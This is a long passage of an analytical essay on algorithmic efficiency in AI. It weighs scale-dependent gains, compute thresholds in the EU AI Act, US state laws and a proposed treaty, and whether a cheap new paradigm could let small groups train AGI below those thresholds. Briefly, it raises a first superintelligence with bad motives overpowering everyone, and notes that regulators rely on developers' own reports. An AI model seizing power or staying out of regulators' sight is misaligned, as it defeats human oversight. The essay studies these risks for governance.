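A rate of 10 times a year would compound to a factor of a million in six years. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, but Ho finds their designs too similar to explain a millionfold saving. Two possible explanations are better data and a few old improvements that became more valuable as developers used more compute.

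Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the second explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They first trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced its modern components with older ones, usually one at a time. Most components made little difference. A newer formula for the output of each artificial neuron gave a compute-equivalent gain of 1.17, and better schedules for slowing down learning gave less than 1.05. Adam, the usual method for adjusting a transformer's parameters, gave a gain of 1.87 over a simpler method.

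When the researchers reversed four of these improvements at once, they measured a combined gain of only 1.33, well below the 3.43 expected if the separate gains multiplied, as people usually assume. The likely reason is that components work best with others of the same generation, so an old part does more damage in a modern network than it did in an old one. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers introducing an improvement reported much larger gains than later papers that compared several.

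The team then compared the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the main design for language until the transformer replaced it in 2017. An LSTM reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. They trained both designs at several sizes, tuning them with equal effort, to see how quickly each design's error fell as compute increased.

At 10¹⁵ FLOP, a tiny training run, the transformer needed about 6 times less compute than the LSTM. At 10¹⁷ FLOP, it needed about 28 times less, according to *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the research organisation Forethought's 2026 analysis of the paper. Extending the trend to a training run of typical size for 2017 gives about 91 times less.

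Such growth follows from the scaling laws. Suppose that the old design's error, after subtracting the part that no model can remove, is *a* × *C*⁻ᵅ when it uses compute *C*, and that the new design's error is *b* × *C*⁻ᵝ. Setting the two errors equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives

compute-equivalent gain = constant × *C*^(1 − α/β)

If α and β are equal, the gain is the same for training runs of any size. If β is larger than α, meaning the new design's error falls faster, the gain grows with compute. In the measurements above, the gain slightly more than doubled with each tenfold increase in compute.

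One other improvement depended strongly on scale. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published advice, known as Kaplan scaling, on how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more text, but it favoured larger models too heavily. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that the two should grow in equal proportion. This correction makes little difference at around 10²⁰ FLOP, but the efficiency gain is nearly tenfold at about 10²³ FLOP.

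Gundlach and colleagues calculated a total efficiency gain of 21,400-fold over the LSTM for a developer whose compute followed the actual growth, which reached about 2 × 10²³ FLOP for a typical notable model in 2025. Moving from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 846, the Chinchilla correction nearly 10, and everything else they counted about 2.6. But by Forethought's reading of the paper, a developer who had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout would have gained only 155-fold.

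To find the doubling time, divide the number of months by the number of times the gain doubled. The period from 2017 to 2025 has 96 months:

- Along the actual growth of compute, 21,400 is about 2¹⁴·⁴, so efficiency doubled 14.4 times, or once every 6.7 months.
- At a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, 155 is about 2⁷·³, so it doubled 7.3 times, or once every 13 months.

The first figure is close to the 8.4 months that Ho and colleagues found. They observed rapid progress, but much of it came from developers buying more compute and gaining more from the transformer.

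Even the 13-month doubling time makes progress look steadier than it was, because most of the 155-fold efficiency gain came from the transformer. The remaining 2.6-fold gain amounts to one doubling every five or six years.

Measured efficiency gains also depend on which design is used for comparison. If a company built transformers of one design and made them larger every year, its algorithms would appear to become 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, but wouldn't improve at all compared with ordinary transformers. Past progress relative to an old design therefore can't show how much further compute requirements will fall.

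### How reliable the totals are

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2025 figure is extrapolated across a millionfold increase in compute, and a small error in the slope would produce a large error in the total. If the gain grew by a factor of 2.0 instead of 2.3 for each tenfold increase in compute, the extrapolated total would be less than half as large.

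Gundlach and colleagues have revised their estimate of the total gain for 2012 to 2023 from 6,930 to 3,360, with a range of 485 to 35,860 under different assumptions. The main text of the revised paper no longer includes the total of 21,400. The gap between the LSTM and the transformer still grows with scale, from 7.9 to 29 in the new measurements. The researchers warn that few people have studied how best to enlarge an LSTM, and that better settings might narrow the gap.

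Some omissions probably make scale look less important than it is. The paper counts mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two other studies in which the gain grew with compute. One found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. A reader of the LessWrong post *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* explains that a mixture-of-experts model and an ordinary one need very different amounts of text for each active parameter, so a test that gives both the same amount understates the gain.

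The paper also leaves out the training that teaches models to reason, which has produced much of the recent progress. That training rewards a model for correct answers, so it can't do much for a model that almost never gets one. Forethought therefore suspects that the value of this training depends on scale, but says there is no conclusive evidence. As evidence against a dependence on scale, Ho points out that models improved during the year before his review without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that improvement more easily than scale does.

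### Small laboratories and fixed caps

In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website published *pretraining progress is mostly data*, a direct test of progress at small scale. The models tested were trained with a method and a public text dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and none used more than 10¹⁹ FLOP. Judged by scores on ten sets of fairly easy questions, efficiency improved by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the whole period. Better data alone gave a factor of 12, and better training methods alone gave a factor of 3.7.

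That is a slow rate, though the experiment could not capture gains that need larger models or longer texts. It also shows that a small laboratory can benefit from progress that has little to do with architecture. Small models may even benefit more than large ones from carefully selected text, because they have less room for useless material. But most of the text collections were selected from the same web crawl, and filtering can improve a fixed stock of text only so much.

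OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better data 8, better learning algorithms 5 and engineering 2.5. Without the hardware, the gain is 100 times, or one doubling every 13 months. This is close to Forethought's figure, partly by luck, since one measures money and the other FLOP. But both show much slower progress for small developers than Ho's 10 times a year.

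Gundlach and colleagues conclude that new algorithms have helped large developers far more than small ones. A frontier company may have become tens of thousands of times more efficient through better algorithms since the LSTM, while a small laboratory gained about as much from better algorithms as from better chips. A new method that works best at large scale increases the lead of whoever has the most compute, which strengthens the performance effect relative to the access effect.

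Forethought applies the same result to limits on training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposed treaty, would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. It assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year, which is one reason it would also restrict research. If much of that fall came from larger training runs, a cap would slow it and so remain effective for longer than the treaty's drafters expect.

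Suppose the compute needed to achieve a given result falls by a factor of 1,000, from 10²⁷ FLOP when a cap begins to 10²⁴ FLOP. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, this takes log(1,000) ÷ log(*r*) years.

| Yearly reduction in compute | Source of the rate | Years to lose a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average for catching up | 1.7 |
| 16 times | MIRI, median for catching up | 2.5 |
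| 10 times | Ho's best guess | 3.0 |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 6.3 |
| 1.9 times (doubling every 13 months) | Forethought, at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP | 10.8 |
| 1.57 times | *pretraining progress is mostly data*, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 15.3 |

A government that expected the cap to last 11 years could find it useless in two and a half. None of the rows is a forecast. The 13-month rate describes progress at a fixed budget a million times smaller than the proposed cap, over a period that included the invention of the transformer. The transformer was a one-time gain, and developers with 10²⁴ FLOP already have most of it. Progress under a cap would depend on what remains to be discovered with that much compute, which nobody has measured. The MIRI rates come from years in which followers always had new and better models to learn from.

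Scale-dependent improvements are less reassuring if training runs keep growing. Forethought argues that they become harder to overlook as compute increases. For example, if nobody had invented the transformer before 2026, even a badly built one would by then have beaten the LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100. Larger runs might also reveal algorithms that nobody can recognise at today's scale, so progress could speed up.

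### What language models can say about a new paradigm

Apart from some work on images, all this evidence concerns neural networks that learn to predict text. Byrnes expects AGI to come from something else, and he uses the same history to argue that AGI could arrive suddenly.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts most of Gundlach and colleagues' account. It estimates that better learning algorithms, apart from the transformer itself, have improved training efficiency by less than 10 times since 2018, or about 30% a year. It concludes that researchers get close to a new approach's best possible efficiency quite soon after adopting it. On this view, the slow progress afterwards is a sign that little was left to gain.

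If Byrnes is right, the first working versions of a new paradigm would be fairly efficient, or would become so soon after, rather than needing enormous data centres for a decade while engineers gradually reduced the compute required. He calls the analogy weak evidence, but thinks a new paradigm would progress even faster because it would not need years of work on training data, and because each experiment would take little compute, so researchers could run them quickly.

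The second difference assumes that the new paradigm needs little compute, so it can't help show that a low-compute route exists. The history also doesn't fit Byrnes's conclusion neatly, because developers used Kaplan scaling for two years before anyone corrected it. Byrnes replies that the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and that finding it took many expensive runs. That is a reasonable explanation for language models, and it fits his view that cheaper experiments would expose such mistakes sooner.

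A reader replied that open data "pretty strongly contradicts" the first version of Byrnes's post, and made three main points.

The reader's first objection was about engineering. Byrnes had allowed for up to 20-fold savings from running the same training more efficiently on the chips. The reader pointed out that large training runs achieved 30% of peak speed in 2019 and still only 38% to 55% in later runs. Byrnes accepted this and rewrote the passage to say that engineers do a great deal of work, but much of it goes into keeping efficiency from falling as clusters grow.

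The reader also objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six of the field's more than 40 innovations. Recent Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use many of the others, including Muon, a method for adjusting parameters that alone roughly halves the compute needed. A member of Gundlach's team answered that the paper covers only innovations up to mid-2023. Byrnes substantially raised his own estimate of the gain, from between 3 and 5 times to 10 times, but improvement of 3 times a year would have produced a gain of about 6,600 times from 2018 to 2026.

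The third point was that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two openly published models from 2023 on a common-sense test with about 10 times less compute. This shows that efficiency can differ greatly between developers at any one time, which is the problem Whitfill found in the 2024 study. It is poor evidence of progress over time, because the older model was more efficient. Byrnes suggested that data might explain the difference, since Gopher's training collection had about 20 times more text from books.

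Another reader thought that Byrnes had defined efficiency too narrowly. Byrnes treats the training that teaches models to reason as a separate category, a new kind of ability. But a small model with such training can match a larger one without it, and Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained the equivalent of 10 times more pre-training compute. Byrnes's categories make sense for explaining how learning algorithms develop. But a regulator who sets a compute threshold needs to know how dangerous a model someone can train below it, whatever the reason, and so needs the broader measure.

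Even on the broader measure, these arguments are about improvements to language models. The transformer was the largest single improvement in this history, but it reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 6 in the smallest experiments, and its full advantage appeared only on large computers. A new paradigm that made AGI possible on a few chips would need an enormous advantage at low compute, which no architecture in this history has had. But the history contains only one change of architecture as large as the transformer, so we can't infer from it how rare such a paradigm would be.

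## Who would find a cheaper route first, and how fast it would spread

If AGI needs very little compute, a lot depends on who discovers how to build it. A large company might keep the method secret for a while, and a government would at least know whom to contact. An academic group would probably publish it. Large companies have far more chips than anyone else, which is a big advantage if the search takes a lot of compute. If it doesn't, thousands of groups could find the method first.

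### The compute behind past discoveries

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured how much compute researchers had used to develop earlier improvements. He chose two language models whose developers had described their training in detail, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. From these and their predecessors he listed 36 innovations in pre-training. For each one, he went back to the original paper and estimated the total compute of its experiments and the combined speed of the chips. Some examples:

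| Innovation | What it does | Compute for the experiments | Combined speed of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits rare words into common fragments | 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 0.02 H100s |
| Transformer | Relates each word to the words before it | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.09 H100s |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention with fewer trips to memory | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.5 H100s |
| ZeRO | Divides the memory that training needs among many chips | Negligible | 50 H100s |

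At a realistic speed, one H100 could repeat all the experiments in the transformer paper in about a day and a half. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training compute, because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation. Checking that the result stays the same doesn't require training a whole model, though a short test may need many chips at once.

Barnett found that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if a government had limited each project to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2. A limit of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. He concludes that such caps would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries. A cap might have even less effect than this, since researchers with less compute would use it more carefully. They might also turn to methods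 that need less compute, and one reader of *Foom & Doom 1* worries that limits on training would push the large companies in that direction too.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, which papers rarely report. They also leave out later teams' tests of whether a method still works in large models, which often take far more compute. He couldn't include innovations that companies keep secret, or methods for training models after pre-training. Finding a new method therefore took more compute than his totals suggest, although a second team that knew what to look for could need less.

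The compute used for experiments is also growing, by about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed real training runs, while compute per dollar grew only 1.3-fold a year. If both of Barnett's trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. That is small for a frontier company but too much for most universities, so improvements to language models may increasingly come from large companies.

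A new paradigm would probably start with small experiments, as the transformer did. But the transformer came from a team at Google, which could have run much larger experiments. Low compute requirements let more people join the search, but we can't infer from them who is likely to succeed.

More people can now afford experiments that use roughly as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime. One reply to *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that 3 × 10²³ FLOP cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost $30,000 by 2030. On the less favourable assumptions of Sastry and colleagues, the same amount of computation would cost about $1.6 million, which many companies could still afford.

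Another reader looked at how fast the field is growing. The number of papers on AI and machine learning has doubled about every two years since the 1990s. If that continues and superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is six years away, almost 90% of the papers that will precede it have yet to be written. If the crucial idea is equally likely to appear in any of those papers, past or future, it most likely hasn't appeared yet. This is a very rough model of discovery, but it makes decades of failure look less discouraging, because most of the effort may still lie ahead.

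### Laboratories with private money

Private investors now put far more into this search than safety funders do. In January 2026 The Decoder reported that Flapping Airplanes, a start-up working on data efficiency, had raised $180 million. In October it raised another $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation (Stanciuc, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, 2026). It has nothing on sale yet. Flourish, the start-up linked to the fly-brain claim, raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation (Tech Times, *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish*, 2026).

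| Laboratory | Money | What it is looking for |
|---|---|---|
| Flapping Airplanes | $180 million in January 2026, $1 billion in October | Training with much less data and compute |
| AMI Labs, founded by Yann LeCun | About $1 billion in March 2026 | AI built around models of the world |
| Flourish | $500 million in June 2026 | The brain's "core algorithm", from maps of real neurons |
| Core Automation | Sought $500 million to $1 billion in January 2026 | Models that learn continuously from 100 times less data |

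The first three have together raised about $2.7 billion, more than thirty times the budget of ARIA's Safeguarded AI. Stanciuc also mentions Mirendil, which raised $200 million in June, as one of a growing number of start-ups that do research before building products.

Not all of this money pays for a search for new learning algorithms. Flapping Airplanes is considering replacements for gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments by which neural networks learn. But it is also rewriting the software that runs Nvidia's chips, and one of its founders told Bloomberg that getting 10% more out of each chip would be extremely valuable. That gain would be useful, but far smaller than a thousandfold saving. Flourish wants a system that runs on 20 to 50 watts, about as much as a laptop. Better chips could help it reach this energy target without any reduction in FLOP. According to Tech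 Times, Flourish hasn't shown a working system that matches its ambitions.

These companies don't much resemble the small groups Byrnes has in mind. At the rental price Sastry and colleagues assume, $1 billion would rent about 20,000 H100s for a year. A customer of that size would stand out in any cloud company's records, and its directors would be easy to find. Flapping Airplanes plans to eventually sell its technology so that other companies can use AI more cheaply. It could do this without revealing the algorithm, and with $1 billion of investors' money, it has a strong reason to try. If start-ups like this hire researchers who would otherwise have published, private funding might make a discovery come sooner but spread more slowly.

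Secrecy would also make the discovery harder for outsiders to notice. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that a project needing few chips would be under little pressure to earn money early. Its engineers would rather improve the system than prepare it for customers, so superintelligence might arrive before they had finished testing. Byrnes guesses that going from a clearly promising system to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, or at most a year for a team of thirty.

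### AI systems as researchers

The search for a cheaper route may not depend on human researchers for much longer. In September 2026 OpenAI's "Research acceleration" announced that the company had, by its own measurements, built an "automated research intern". This is a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and choose the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. In the same month Anthropic reported that, according to ratings made by its own models, Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

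Many people who expect language models to lead to AGI think that those models will discover any new paradigm. The discovery would then happen inside a few large companies, as part of an acceleration that governments could already see. Those companies would have the strongest research systems and the most chips to run them, so they would probably be the first to use the new paradigm.

Byrnes had replied to this argument in 2025. First, he thinks the prediction is wrong. He expects language models to help researchers the way search engines and programming libraries do, without becoming researchers themselves. Second, he isn't sure it would matter if he were wrong. He sees the period before the new paradigm as a smaller problem, one that most AI safety researchers already work on, and he wants to prepare for the period after it.

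The first reply looks weaker than when he wrote it, because no search engine can do several days of research. But the new evidence doesn't refute it. OpenAI's milestone covers well-defined tasks, and "find out how intelligence works" is very badly defined. The large companies have also had enough compute for small experiments for years. Running at a realistic speed, 100,000 H100s could do as much computation as the transformer paper's experiments in just over a second. If finding a new paradigm took only a great many small experiments, one of these companies could have run them already. They have lacked the right idea, or somebody willing to pursue it. Jerry Tworek, who founded Core Automation, says he left OpenAI because fundamental research of this kind was no longer a priority there. He has a reason to say so as the founder of a rival, but if he is right, it would help to explain why the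 companies with the most compute haven't found a replacement for their own methods.

Who discovers the method affects how fast it spreads, so Byrnes's second reply is less convincing as an answer about governance, though it makes sense for someone studying how to make brain-like AGI safe. A large company whose own systems discovered the method could at least delay its release. But research agents are also for sale, so a start-up or a university group could use them to look for the same thing.

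### How efficiency spreads a capability

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of making AI more efficient. It measures efficiency as performance per dollar, which includes gains from cheaper chips as well as better algorithms. For example, training a program to recognise photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Many more people could then afford that result, which is the access effect, and a company that still spent $1,000 could get a better one, which is the performance effect.

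Suppose a company can afford a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP and a university group can afford one of 10²³. Some dangerous capability, such as designing a new pathogen, takes 10²⁴ FLOP. Then someone publishes a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 10, and both adopt it.

| | Company | University group |
|---|---|---|
| Compute it can afford | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP |
| What that is worth with the new method, in old-method FLOP | 10²⁷ | 10²⁴ |
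| Dangerous capability before? | Yes | No |
| Dangerous capability after? | Yes | Yes |

The company is still 1,000 times ahead and can now build something nobody could build before, but the university group now has the dangerous capability. If the gain had depended on scale, with a factor of 10 for the company and only 2 for the group, the group would have had the equivalent of 2 × 10²³ FLOP and stayed below the danger level.

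With steady progress and fixed budgets, the group reaches each new capability after the company does, when the compute required has fallen by a further factor of 1,000. That takes 3.0 years if the requirement falls tenfold a year, and 6.3 years if it falls threefold. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use this period to learn what the capability can do and prepare defences. They also recommend closer oversight of the biggest developers, because those developers will usually be the first to encounter a danger.

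When Pilz and colleagues wrote, leading companies were doubling their spending on training compute every two years, which lengthens the delay. Secrecy also lengthens it. OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023, and Pilz and colleagues thought that such methods were by then spreading mainly through employees who changed jobs. A company that publishes its trained model, or fails to prevent its theft, reduces the delay to zero. And when performance on a task has a ceiling, everyone eventually reaches it. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so nobody can be far ahead.

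All of this assumes that compute requirements fall gradually enough to come within the company's reach well before the university group's. A new paradigm might bring AGI within reach of both at once. Suppose AGI would take 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, more than even the company can manage, and someone discovers Byrnes's route, which takes 2 × 10²² FLOP. Both the company and the group would then have enough compute on the same day. The company could do a run 5,000 times larger than necessary, which might give it a much better AGI, but its extra chips would no longer ensure that it got there first, because that would depend on who knew the algorithm.

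### DeepSeek and the open models

DeepSeek is the best-known case of a smaller developer catching up through efficiency. Its December 2024 technical report for DeepSeek-V3 puts the cost of the training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta had used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than eleven times as much, to train the largest Llama 3 model a few months earlier. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than that model on most of the tests in DeepSeek's report.

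Some of that difference came from Meta's decision to use a standard transformer, because it was easier to train reliably, while DeepSeek used a mixture of experts. The leading closed companies don't publish their training compute, so outsiders can't tell how much more efficient DeepSeek was than they were.

DeepSeek also built mostly on other people's ideas. It had developed 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, and he thinks even that count may overstate its share, because developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek then published its methods and its trained models, and another Chinese company, Moonshot, used a very similar design for Kimi K2 in 2025. This is how the access effect works when developers publish, with each team starting from what the last one released.

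The leading developers stayed ahead. DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI showed its first, and OpenAI released a stronger one in April. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best downloadable models were, on average, about three months behind the best models of any kind. There was still a gap in September 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on an index of many tests compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best downloadable model scored 46.3, according to its developer, Xiaomi. A difference in points doesn't convert neatly into months, and tuning for well-known tests can hide part of the gap.

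A lag of a few months is much shorter than the years in the example above, partly because the followers are richer than a university group. Also, anyone with enough hardware can download and run an open model, so one developer's training run can give all of them the capability. But DeepSeek still progressed gradually, using large machines. Training V3 took about 160 times as much compute as Byrnes thinks AGI would need, and it used a cluster of about 2,000 data-centre chips, which an inspector could have found.

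### Whether a lead protects anyone

People who propose compute governance often treat the leaders' advantage as a reason not to worry about small users. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe one such scheme, in which a tamper-resistant device on each AI chip would prove how the chip's owner had used it. They accept that criminals could probably still obtain small amounts of unregistered compute, but think this would probably not prevent the scheme from governing the most powerful models, which they expect to be the main source of international risk.

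That is reasonable as long as a small amount of compute produces only a weak model, and a weak model can't do much harm. Byrnes disputes both conditions. The cost of his preferred example, ten H100s running for eleven weeks, supports his guess that tens of thousands of actors could train AGI. The run would cost about $100,000 at Sastry and colleagues' price, and far more than ten thousand companies and universities could pay that. Fewer would have the skill at first, but skill would matter less if somebody published a working program.

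The second condition fails if, as Byrnes argues, the danger depends on how capable a system is in absolute terms rather than relative to other systems. In that case, a system stronger than the university group's helps only if its owner can use it to stop the weaker one.

Whether this is possible depends on the type of attack. Pilz and colleagues expect that large developers could use better models to find and repair software flaws before weaker models exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, because a very capable model might not quickly find a cure for a poison designed by a weaker one. They also mention an exception to the rule that danger starts with the largest developers. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. They warn that similar tools could help someone make a biological weapon, and the largest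 developers' lead in general models gives little protection against this.

A lead can itself be dangerous if the leader's AGI has bad motives. Byrnes expects the first superintelligence to have enough of an advantage to overpower everyone else, including other AI systems, if it chose to. He can imagine a careful developer using its lead to slow down and run more tests, but it would have to be far ahead and keep the algorithm extremely secret, and he thinks this would gain months at best.

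Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied at length to *Foom & Doom 1*, instead expects people to build worse versions of the new paradigm before the good one, and expects those versions to need enormous computers to do anything useful. He expects somebody with a much bigger cluster to have trained a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers might also combine an early version with language models, which would make the change more gradual. He points out that the core of a modern language model would fit into a 30-page guide, yet the field needed many years to get from the basic idea to today's systems.

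Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He says he might go slightly higher out of respect for people who disagree. Because this scenario is so specific, a slower surprise, or one from a somewhat larger group, is more likely. He gives about a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, there will be a sudden jump worth at least two years of normal progress.

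Byrnes answers that worse versions of a new paradigm will exist, but nobody will care about them. Language models can already do so much that a new paradigm will seem important only when it does something they can't, and he thinks it will be nearly finished by then. He also doubts that developers could improve language models by adding parts of the brain's design, because he thinks the cortex is the part that matters and AI companies already know about the other useful components.

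Another reader found support for Greenblatt in evolution. Natural selection keeps a change only if it helps, so each of the brain's innovations must have been useful by the time the next one arrived. If there are twenty, researchers who have found ten should have something that works moderately well. A third reader replied that researchers might not find the innovations in the order evolution did. Someone who copies a steam engine one part at a time may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. Both arguments are plausible, and neuroscientists don't know enough about the cortex to say which describes it better.

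Even if Greenblatt is right, the early systems on large clusters would only give governments a warning. Governments would have perhaps a year or two to act before the same method worked on hardware almost anyone could buy.

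## Which rules fail at which reduction in compute

A government with a year or two of warning would first need to know which of its rules still worked. That would depend on how far the compute needed for AGI had fallen, because most compute-based rules take effect at a fixed number of FLOP or chips.

xAI's Grok 4 makes a convenient starting point. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training it took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 25 times as much as GPT-4. Suppose that AGI would take that much with today's methods, and that a new architecture then divided the requirement by 10, 100 or more. The starting figure could easily be wrong, since nobody knows how much compute today's methods would need or whether they would ever succeed. If they would need ten times more than Grok 4, the new architecture would have to save ten times more to fall below the same threshold.

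### Where the lines are

The higher of the two compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act is 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must then assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. They can argue that their model is an exception.

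The lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model above that threshold probably counts as general-purpose if it can produce language or turn text into images or video. *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025), a briefing by the law firm BCLP, compares the figure to the compute typically used to train a model with one billion parameters. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026.

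According to its *Recital 111* page, the European Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact match those of models above that threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

Some US states have passed their own laws with compute thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to those who also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two figures and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also combines a compute test with a revenue test.

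A much stricter set of rules exists only as a draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from inspectors. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and acknowledges that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

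Some proposed caps are much higher. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023) gives an example limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, which would allow a training run the size of Grok 4's even with no improvement in the method. It would also limit how fast anyone could run an AI to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, a million times the speed Byrnes thinks a human-level AGI needs.

The table applies these thresholds to smaller and smaller training runs. It leaves out the Commission's power to designate a model, which has no compute minimum, and export controls, which depend on the chips rather than the training run.

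| Reduction | Training compute, FLOP | Enacted laws whose thresholds it exceeds | Proposed treaty | Time on 16 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Nearest brain-based totals, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10²⁶ | California, New York, both EU thresholds | Banned | 2,500 years | 160,000 | 10²⁷ (Cotra's lifetime anchor) |
| 10 | 5 × 10²⁵ | Both EU thresholds | Banned | 250 years | 16,000 | 6.3 × 10²⁵ (top of Carlsmith's range) |
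| 100 | 5 × 10²⁴ | Lower EU threshold | Banned | 25 years | 1,600 | None |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10²³ | Lower EU threshold | Needs approval | 2.5 years | 160 | 6.3 × 10²³ (Carlsmith's "more likely than not" enough) |
| 10,000 | 5 × 10²² | None | Needs approval | 90 days | 16 | 6.3 × 10²² (Byrnes's upper bound); 2 × 10²² (his guess for AGI) |
| 100,000 | 5 × 10²¹ | None | No approval needed | 9 days | 2 | 6.3 × 10²¹ (Byrnes's preferred synapse count and firing rate) |

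The times are based on each H100 performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, or 40% of its peak. Scher and colleagues assume that developers compute with less precise numbers, which makes the chip about 2.5 times faster. At that speed, 16 chips would finish a run of 5 × 10²² FLOP in 37 days and a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year.

A training run would fall below the California and New York thresholds if it used 5 times less compute than Grok 4, and below the EU's higher threshold if it used 50 times less. It would fall below the threshold for the treaty's ban at a 500-fold reduction, the EU's lower threshold at 5,000-fold and the threshold for the treaty's approval requirement at 50,000-fold. If Byrnes is right about the brain, a training run for AGI would fall below the thresholds of every enacted law in the table, but both EU thresholds would still cover it if the top of Carlsmith's range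 is right.

The EU AI Act covers models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP but does little about their dangers. It requires developers to provide documentation and have a copyright policy, but not to assess catastrophic risk. It also exempts models developed and used only for scientific research, which is how most work on alternative architectures begins.

The designation power could fill part of this gap. Annex XIII of the Act (reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*) lists what the Commission should consider, starting with the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the amount of compute. A small, efficient AGI might look harmless on all three. The list also includes test results and the number of users, so the Commission could still designate the model for what it can do. But officials can't designate a model they don't know exists, and if the developer is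 unknown, they might not find out about the model until after its release.

Officials depend heavily on what developers tell them, even when the companies are famous. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents. It also describes an open letter from campaigners and researchers, including Stuart Russell, asking the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about compute and test results. A laboratory with 16 chips and no products would give officials much less to check.

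### Lowering a threshold

The obvious response to a more efficient method is to lower the threshold. Article 51 of the AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with better algorithms or more efficient hardware, but it doesn't give a formula or a timetable.

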